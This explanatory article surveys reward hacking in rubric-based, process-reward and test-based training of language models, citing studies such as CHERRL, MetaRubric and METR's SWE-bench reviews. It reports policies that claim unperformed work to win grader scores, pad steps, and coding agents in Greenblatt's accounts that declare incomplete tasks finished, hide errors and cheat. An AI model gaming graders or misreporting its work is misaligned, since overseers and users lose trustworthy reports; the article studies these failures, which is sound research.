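In Fan and Yoon's remedy, also called MetaRubric, the grader scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the answer and the permitted evidence support it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. An answer that mentions regional guidelines without asking for the patient's location might get 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, so it would earn nothing. The same grader gives all three scores, so it can still be wrong about what is present. As a further check, a small separate model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, and the policy earns a bonus when the small model answers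 correctly.

MetaRubric also limits the reward for answers that contain unsupported claims or padding, and it trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact. Between training stages, it rewords ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

Compared with GRPO with a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a biomedical question-answering test, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three base models. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest conversations, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points. Changing the training algorithm instead of the reward achieved much of the same improvement. The GRPO variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA and slightly beat it on the hard HealthBench conversations for one of the three models.

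The evidence checks also seem to matter less than the changes to the rubric. Removing the checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the hard HealthBench conversations by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. A model retrained from the beginning with the final, reworded rubric scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, while the full method reached 13.0. These benchmark scores don't directly measure how much vacuous credit fell.

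### Answers that claim to be good

Some policies learn to tell the grader they have done work that they have not done. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a trained policy to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an extra constraint. The policy described a derivation without giving one, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended by stating that the answer met the rubric criteria. The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. Another policy wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.65.

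The two policies had the same grader but were prepared differently. Before reinforcement learning, the first policy learned to imitate complete answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric and was instructed to maximize its score. The second wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search flagged claims of quality or compliance in 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's.

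The researchers then regraded the flagged answers with the same model, telling it to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. So Qwen3-32B could recognize most of the empty claims once the prompt warned about them. A stricter prompt is an easy fix for a trick that developers already know about. But regrading finished answers can't show whether a policy trained against the stricter prompt would find another trick.

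The problem persisted in a second run without the instruction to maximize the score, in which the imitation-trained policy learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the grader gave it 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### Planting a bias to see when exploitation starts

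In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which mistakes the grader makes or when the policy starts exploiting them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by planting a known bias. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the ordinary rubric reward whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase or praise for itself. CHERRL records the rubric reward and the bonus separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts gaining the bonus by sacrificing its rubric score.

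They date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature both pass a threshold. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common date. Qwen3-4B exploited the bias in six of eight runs:

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Start (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing remarks | Medicine | 1.02 | 68 |
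| Phrases such as "feel free" | Medicine | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words such as "empower" | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Within each task, exploitation started later when the ratio was lower. The covariance rule would predict this, because a feature that is more common in good answers spreads even before the bonus has much effect. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

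The same rule explains why exploitation can stay hidden and then spread quickly. If a share $p$ of answers has the feature, the bonus adds $0.5\,p(1-p)$ to the rate at which that share grows. This is about 0.005 when 1% of answers have the feature and 0.105 when 30% do, so the bonus drives growth about 20 times as fast. (GRPO rescales rewards, so actual speeds will differ.) If no answer in a group has the feature, none earns the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of rarity explains the two runs without exploitation. One gave the bonus for blessing phrases in instruction following, and the other gave it for a special format in medicine.

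Exploiting the grader hurt performance on the task itself, though it didn't always push scores below the base model's. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the base model scored 31.7 and ordinary rubric training raised this to 33.3, while the three policies trained with deliberately biased graders scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8 and ordinary training raised this to 47.4. The self-praising policy fell to 36.1, but the other two scored 43.2 and 44.4, which were smaller improvements over the base model than ordinary training produced.

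CHERRL also tests whether a monitor can find the start of exploitation without seeing the bonus. Two simple monitors checked 16 evenly spaced points in each run, reading three answers at a time along with the policy's reasoning. Both failed on all three medical runs, and showing one of them the reward didn't help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads from a few answers to most.

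An AI agent that could compare different stages of training and run its own calculations detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated its timing with an average error of 20 steps. General coding assistants also detected all six, but their average timing errors were larger, at 33 to 70 steps. Every run in this comparison contained exploitation, so it did not measure false alarms. The planted habits also leave words or layouts that a program can count, whereas a subtly wrong medical explanation might not.

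### Whether the stronger graders are right

Most of these measurements use stronger language models as the standard, and those models make mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to identifying passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80. The weak training grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

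Physicians don't agree with one another much better. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 57 to 73 between physicians, depending on the theme, and 71 for GPT-4.1 as a grader. These studies used different answers and criteria, so we can conclude only that a score around 80 is respectable.

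The strong training grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science against the expert labels, about the same as the panel. The labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel over the grader when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% exploitation measured under the strong grader may be ordinary disagreement between graders. The much higher and rising rates under the weak grader are harder to explain this way.

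A harder problem is that the experts judged answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these graders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that agreement on fixed answers poorly predicted how reliable a grader remained during training, and that some policies learned to exploit stronger graders as well. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its own test can't rule out that a reference grader's errors change as the policy changes. If training produces answers that exploit the whole panel, the exploitation rate won't count them.

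Some evidence of grader error also comes from cases that don't depend on panels. In CHERRL, the researchers know the bias because they introduced it themselves. The deletion test deliberately removes the required content, and a reader can see that the Boltzmann answer contains no derivation.

### What a better grader would change

The strong grader prevented much of the decline in rubric-free ratings and limited the growth in length. Under the strong grader, medical answers became 2.8 times as long as the base model's, compared with 4.1 times under the weak grader. Science answers became 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.4 times under the weak grader.

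Accurate grading makes it harder to earn credit with half-finished lists, hints and empty assurances. An unnecessary disclaimer still earns the same reward, because the response does contain it and the rubric has a criterion for it. Ten easy items can also still outweigh a wrong triage decision. The strong grader already matched the medical experts about as well as the frontier models did, so more accurate verdicts on the same rubric would probably reverse little of the remaining decline.

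## Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

A program that compares a final answer with the known one avoids most of the mistakes that language-model graders make, but it ignores everything that comes before the answer. Rewarding only the result in this way is outcome supervision. Process supervision rewards the steps that lead to the result. Take the equation

$$(x+3)(2-x)=4$$

One solution expands the product to get $-x^2-x+6=4$, rearranges to $x^2+x-2=0$, factors this into $(x-1)(x+2)=0$, and concludes that $x$ is 1 or −2. A second starts from the claim that one of the factors must be 4 because the product is 4. Setting $x+3=4$ gives 1, and setting $2-x=4$ gives −2. Both values are right only by luck, since with 6 on the right-hand side the same argument gives 3 and −4, when the true solutions are 0 and −1. A third matches the first up to the factored equation, then drops a minus sign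 and concludes that $x$ is 1 or 2.

If these three make up a GRPO group, and every step from the first mistake onwards counts as wrong, the two schemes pay as follows:

| Solution | Outcome reward | Advantage | Share of steps correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 1 | 0.71 | 4 of 4 | 0.98 |
| Invalid step, right answer | 1 | 0.71 | 0 of 2 | −1.37 |
| Sound, with a slip at the end | 0 | −1.41 | 3 of 4 | 0.39 |

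The outcome reward reinforces the lucky argument as strongly as the sound one and discourages the three correct steps in the last solution. The step reward avoids both problems, but it reinforces a solution that gives the user a wrong answer.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two schemes on GSM8K. It reports how often a model's final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. The base model had 70 billion parameters, and each method chose its final solution from 96 samples.

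| Training and selection | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded by an outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Rewarded by a step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods produced nearly equal numbers of wrong answers, but the one that rewarded answers produced faulty reasoning more often. That difference is uncertain, because the 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The last two methods also began by training the model to imitate human solutions, so it had already learned from examples of sound reasoning.

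The reward model in the third row was trained only on final answers, to predict after each step whether the solution would end correctly. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In school word problems, a wrong step probably rarely leads to the right answer, so the two kinds of label are nearly the same.

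Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the individual steps of solutions and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. A model trained on such labels to score steps is called a process reward model. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models were better than a majority vote at choosing among finished solutions, but much less successful as a training reward. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, listed process reward models among their failed attempts and rewarded checkable answers instead.

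Step labels have also become cheaper. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how developers replaced expensive human labels with sampling. A model continues many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. After "one of the factors must be 4", almost every continuation would reach the right answer, 1 and −2, so the invalid step would score close to 1. Several newer methods have a language model judge the reasoning against a rubric written for each problem.

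### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), Mang, Chen and colleagues studied the unsound reasoning that gets rewarded when only the final answer is scored. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four solutions to each of 170 benchmark questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways bad reasoning had led to right answers, and four annotators with mathematical training checked the solutions and refined the list. By the annotators' labels, 152 of 403 right answers (38%) rested on unsound reasoning.

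The published tally by type covers 131 cases:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests three values of $n$ and declares a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After confused work, writes the right value with no derivation | 21 |
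| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The flaws in unsound solutions range from small lapses in rigour to having no argument at all. To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions were unsound in other ways. Many of the answers were integers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would rarely include the correct one. The model may have memorized some answers before training began, though the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

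Stronger models made such mistakes too. The small model had reached correct answers to 32 questions only through unsound reasoning. On these questions, annotators rejected the reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26. The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### A rubric for the reasoning

For the proposed fix, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Mang and colleagues instructed it to write criteria that any valid method could meet and that targeted the listed failures, for example by requiring a stated link between consecutive steps. They removed problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference. Gemini then scored a range of solutions against the rubrics, and they trained another 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. During reinforcement learning,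 this Rubric Reward Model used each problem's rubric to score solutions from 0 to 10, and this score replaced the answer reward. The rest of the training stayed the same.

This reward model was better at spotting unsound solutions than both an existing process reward model and a small model prompted with the list of failures. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were still unsound.

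| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 questions with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, counting only sound solutions | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Right answers in the human-labelled sample | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound solutions among them | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |

Scoring the reasoning also improved the answers, which is a clear case of spillover if we ignore that the rubric also covers results. How much it improved soundness depends on the measure. On AIME, a competition with 30 questions, a question counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts is sound. In the human-labelled sample, sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of unsound ones hardly changed.

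Mang and colleagues emphasize a 71% drop in miracle steps, from 175 to 50. Gemini counted these steps, and the count excludes solutions to which Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so it omits the failures that this kind of reward can't detect. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and left more room for mistakes. Some of the remaining unsound solutions may therefore be less seriously flawed than the earlier ones.

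Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged soundness in the AIME results, so its judgments could have favoured the rubric-trained model, but the human labels suggest they didn't. Gemini accepted only 9 of 304 unsound solutions. It rejected 93 of 555 sound ones, at about the same rate for both models, so both models' soundness scores are probably somewhat low.

### Whether answer rewards make reasoning worse

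By the covariance rule, answer rewards make sound reasoning rarer if it reaches the right answer less often than the alternatives do.

Suppose a weak model attempts a full derivation half the time and gets 20% of those answers right. The other half of the time, it recalls a likely answer, writes some algebra around it, and is right 35% of the time. The covariance between derivation and reward is 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.35), or about −0.04, so training initially favours recall. If the derivations succeeded 50% of the time, the sign would reverse and soundness would improve without anyone scoring it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. It proves that answer rewards can recover the correct steps if those steps improve the chance of success enough, and that training may settle on something worse when the base model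 is too weak to turn correct steps into correct answers.

Experiments on questions about images fall between these cases. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), answer rewards raised accuracy above the base model's but didn't change the share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning. The gain in accuracy was therefore a rise in right answers that the reasoning didn't support. A reward that also ranked the right answers to each question against one another raised the share of right and consistent answers to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for answer rewards alone.

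*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding correct answers encourages models to guess a candidate and check it, because a lucky guess is rewarded and giving up never is. It offers this as a hypothesis to test in a controlled training experiment.

### Grading proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so the reward has to be based on the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader to give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grader's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's.

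That reward was a form of outcome supervision. A grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that the proof didn't contain. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the cited errors existed and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the first grader's reward raised the average quality of the first grader's reviews from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The second grader both supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so these figures may overstate it.

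The model that writes proofs must also review its own work. Its reward, for output in the required format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

where $R_{\text{review}}$ is the accuracy of the score the model gives itself multiplied by the quality of its review. If a proof deserves 0, a model that claims a perfect score earns nothing, while one that correctly explains the flaw earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate review earns 1. Admitting failure therefore pays, but much less than succeeding.

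According to expert graders, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. It used 64 initial proofs per problem and up to 16 rounds of revision. Without a matching run trained on answer rewards, it is hard to tell how much of this performance came from scoring proofs and how much from the base model and the large search.

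### Giving each step its own credit

A proof score still applies to the whole solution, so good and bad steps share the same reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge every step. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

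In their method, SRaR, the policy numbers its steps and a grader links each rubric item to the step it concerns. Items can reward expected reasoning, penalize known mistakes or reward an unusually good idea. Every token in step $k$ of solution $i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term compares the solution's outcome reward $r_i$ with the group's average. Most of that reward is for a correct answer, and a little is for format. In the second term, $d_{k,i}$ is the rubric credit for step $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that credit across the steps numbered $k$ in all the group's solutions. The solution that lost a minus sign would still have a negative first term at every step, but the second term could be positive for its sound factoring and offset some of the penalty there.

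Steps with the same number don't always serve the same purpose. In the example, the second step of the sound solution rearranges the equation, while the second step of the lucky argument already solves for $x$. Comparing the credit for these two steps can reward a difference in layout instead of quality.

The model trained with SRaR averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when the same rubric produced one reward per solution and 67.3% when the reward depended on the answer. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, it got 14 right answers, all with only correct steps. With one rubric reward per solution, 10 of 12 right answers had only correct steps. The same was true of all four of the untrained model's right answers, so these numbers are too small to show much about how sound the reasoning was.

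The difference in repetition was larger. Rewarding whole solutions by rubric had taught the policy to keep rechecking its work, averaging 25.4 self-correcting phrases per solution, up from 0.9 before training. SRaR lowered this to 14.8 and reduced the share of solutions stuck in some kind of loop from 48.1% to 26.5%.

### How step scores can reward extra steps

Step rewards create a different opportunity, because the policy decides how many steps to write. Suppose a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The solution with the lost minus sign can then raise its score by splitting each of its three correct steps into five smaller ones:

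| Output | Sum | Average | Weakest step | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution, 4 steps | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Slip at the end, 4 steps | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, split into 16 steps | 15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| "Thank you." | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the grader finds nothing wrong with a polite remark. When the scores are summed, the padded wrong solution earns almost four times as much as the sound one.

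Reinforcement learning normally values each action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. Cheng and colleagues identify this summing as the main reason training on process reward models fails. In one of their examples, a solution had three planning steps followed by six that carried out the plan, some of them incorrectly. The planning steps scored well and the errors scored badly, so summing made planning more likely and calculation less likely, and the policy learned to describe an approach without solving the problem.

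The paper proposes valuing a solution by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest gets the weakest step's score as its value, and later steps get zero. Adding good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases a solution's value. In the example with the plan, this rule made all nine steps less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a process reward model trained on PRM800K. With summing, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the weakest-step rule, the best checkpoint scored 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from answer rewards. Training with this rule also matched the answer-trained model's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

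The policy still learned to exploit the reward under this rule, but later. Around step 270, process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, as the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's design, which processes text from left to right and so scores each step without information about whether a solution follows. The rule also favours short solutions. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being correct, a four-step solution has an 81% chance of containing no wrong step, while a twenty-step solution has only a 36% chance.

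Averaging step scores can lead a policy to add unnecessary steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a model's overall verdict. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, as it broke simple additions into several calculations. With another version of the reward, it wrote whole solutions as a single step. SRaR collapsed in the same way when Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between solutions.

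### Combining answer and step rewards

An answer reward leaves the reasoning unscored, while a step reward leaves it open whether the steps ever amount to a solution. Each check covers the other's most obvious gap, and Cheng and colleagues found that a small dose of answer checking was enough to help. They supplied known answers for a tenth of their 8,000 training problems and used step scores throughout:

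| Base model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best for all three models, and the polite non-answers disappeared. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the advantage over step rewards came from one 40-question test. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 45.4 to 46.0.

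How the two rewards are combined also matters. If the answer and the share of correct steps each count for half, the lucky argument earns 0.50 and the solution with the lost minus sign earns 0.38, so a right answer still makes up for having no valid reasoning. Multiplying the rewards gives both solutions zero but removes partial credit. SRaR normalizes the two rewards separately before adding them, which keeps a high rubric score from changing how the answers compare. Separate normalization seems to matter less than crediting the right steps, because merging the rewards before assigning them to steps lowered average accuracy by only half a point.

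Combined rewards can still fail when neither check penalizes a flaw. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. The problem was now unreadable solutions rather than missing ones. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer, and the step model had never learned to penalize repetition. Training collapsed five updates after the first such solutions appeared.

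One way to limit this is to use step scores only as penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) scores each action of an AI agent either 0 or −1, using programs that check for habits such as repeating the same command. The agent can't earn reward by adding steps. It can still avoid penalties by doing less, so it needs a separate reward for finishing the task.

Even flawless steps may not show how a model reached a right answer, because a model that remembers the answer could write a valid derivation that played no part in producing it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone and whether the model's answer depends on that reasoning. Answer rewards don't reliably produce either quality, but adding measures of both to the reward improved them without lowering accuracy.

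## What coding and research agents leave undone when only tests are checked

In programming, passing the tests corresponds to getting the right final answer. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with what the developer expects. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, describes a programming task in its *Research Update* (2025) that involves a function for cutting a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. A human developer had written 26 tests for it. In one test, the input is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the function must return the second character, the pizza. A reward of 1 for passing all 26 tests is in effect an all-or-nothing rubric, and 24 of its 26 criteria concern what the function does with particular inputs.

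Two versions that return the right strings earn the same reward, however different their code is. The human developer called an existing function to count the characters, while the AI agent wrote a new helper, which gives the project more code to maintain. The tests don't cover that, nor do they check whether the documentation explains the function, another programmer can follow the code, or the change includes its own tests.

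Tests can also miss security problems, even though security concerns how code behaves. A function that opens whatever file a user names may pass every test that uses "report.txt" but still return a password file when someone enters a path that leads outside the intended folder. A test could catch this, but only if someone thinks to test for that attack.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) measured this gap with 200 feature requests from open-source projects. In every case, the human programmers who first built the feature had introduced a vulnerability. SWE-agent, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of the requests but secure code for only 10.5%. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem. The result shows how much insecure code can pass functional tests. It isn't evidence that agents are more careless than people,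 because the original programmers had failed on every request.

### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

In the 2025 study, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. Without seeing the developers' tests, the agent passed all of them in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

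| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 64% | 50% |

METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the passing changes ready, about a third of the time the original developer took for the whole task. Both projects are mature and have strict standards, so the agent might do better on code that fewer people have to maintain.

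Four passing changes are too few to support much, and METR's staff do not decide what goes into these projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, which counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues and 47 of the original human changes, without knowing which were AI-written.

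The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divides the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. On average, the share of AI changes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would accept before this adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. If maintainers had accepted 68% of the passing AI changes, as they did with the human ones, they would have merged about 39% of all AI changes.

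METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
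| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizons are less reliable than the acceptance rates, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized that many of the rejected changes had functional errors that the tests had missed, not just poor style. The reasons also varied by model. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

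The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so some of that difference may reflect one person's strictness. METR made the review more lenient by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, but the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a first review. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems.

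Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for a different but valid solution. This seems to have mattered little here, since maintainers who looked at changes that had failed the tests found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. The models may also have seen the benchmark's solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends another. But a remembered solution would probably satisfy the maintainer as well as pass the tests, so contamination doesn't obviously explain the gap.

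### Large tasks that end early

The tasks in both METR studies were fairly small and already had tests. Ryan Greenblatt uses agents on much larger and vaguer projects. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" failed to do everything a large task required and then reported that it had finished. It typically skipped the harder parts, where it was likely to fail and a program couldn't easily check the result.

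One of Greenblatt's examples shows how passing tests can hide unfinished work. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, in which a program can start one job while another is still waiting, and to make the program interruptible at certain points. The agent wrote a plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions next to the old ones, but left the program using the old ones, built no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

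In several of Greenblatt's other cases, the agent also left out a problem that it could identify when asked. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. It mentioned the errors only when asked. Another built a dataset of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions included the answer to a middle step. It showed a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues.

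Telling the agent to be thorough did not fix this. Greenblatt wrote instructions about overcoming the tendency to stop early, which Opus 4.5 often ignored. When he added an exit checklist, the agent skipped steps or cited time constraints that didn't exist. He then set up the software so that the agent couldn't stop until it had written a sentence declaring the whole task complete, but it sometimes wrote the sentence when the task was incomplete. Using a planning agent to divide up the work and reviewers to look for gaps mostly solved the problem, but made the work slower and more bloated. The agents' write-ups also sometimes misled the reviewers.

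Greenblatt's account, mainly of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, is based on his own experience and informed by conversations with other users. He gives no count of how many tasks went wrong. He says his tasks are unusually hard and hard to check, and that he often leaves agents running unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). But he saw more outright cheating from it, perhaps because he was giving it harder tasks by then.

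A reply to the post described similar behaviour in AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work towards shared goals. Agents there had marked a hacking challenge's tasks as done instead of solving them. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests whether agents can carry out office workflows across several applications, provides some numerical support. In one analysis of failed tasks, Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. The figures don't show how often the agent had evidence of the failure, so they include both honest mistakes and the kind of overselling that Greenblatt describes.

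Zapier counts a task as completed only if every check passes, but it suggests using the share of checks passed as the training reward. An agent trained that way could get most of the reward for a workflow that no customer would accept.

### Newer models on a research group's own work

In April, Greenblatt forecast about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He expected them to last longest where even experts disagree about what good work is.

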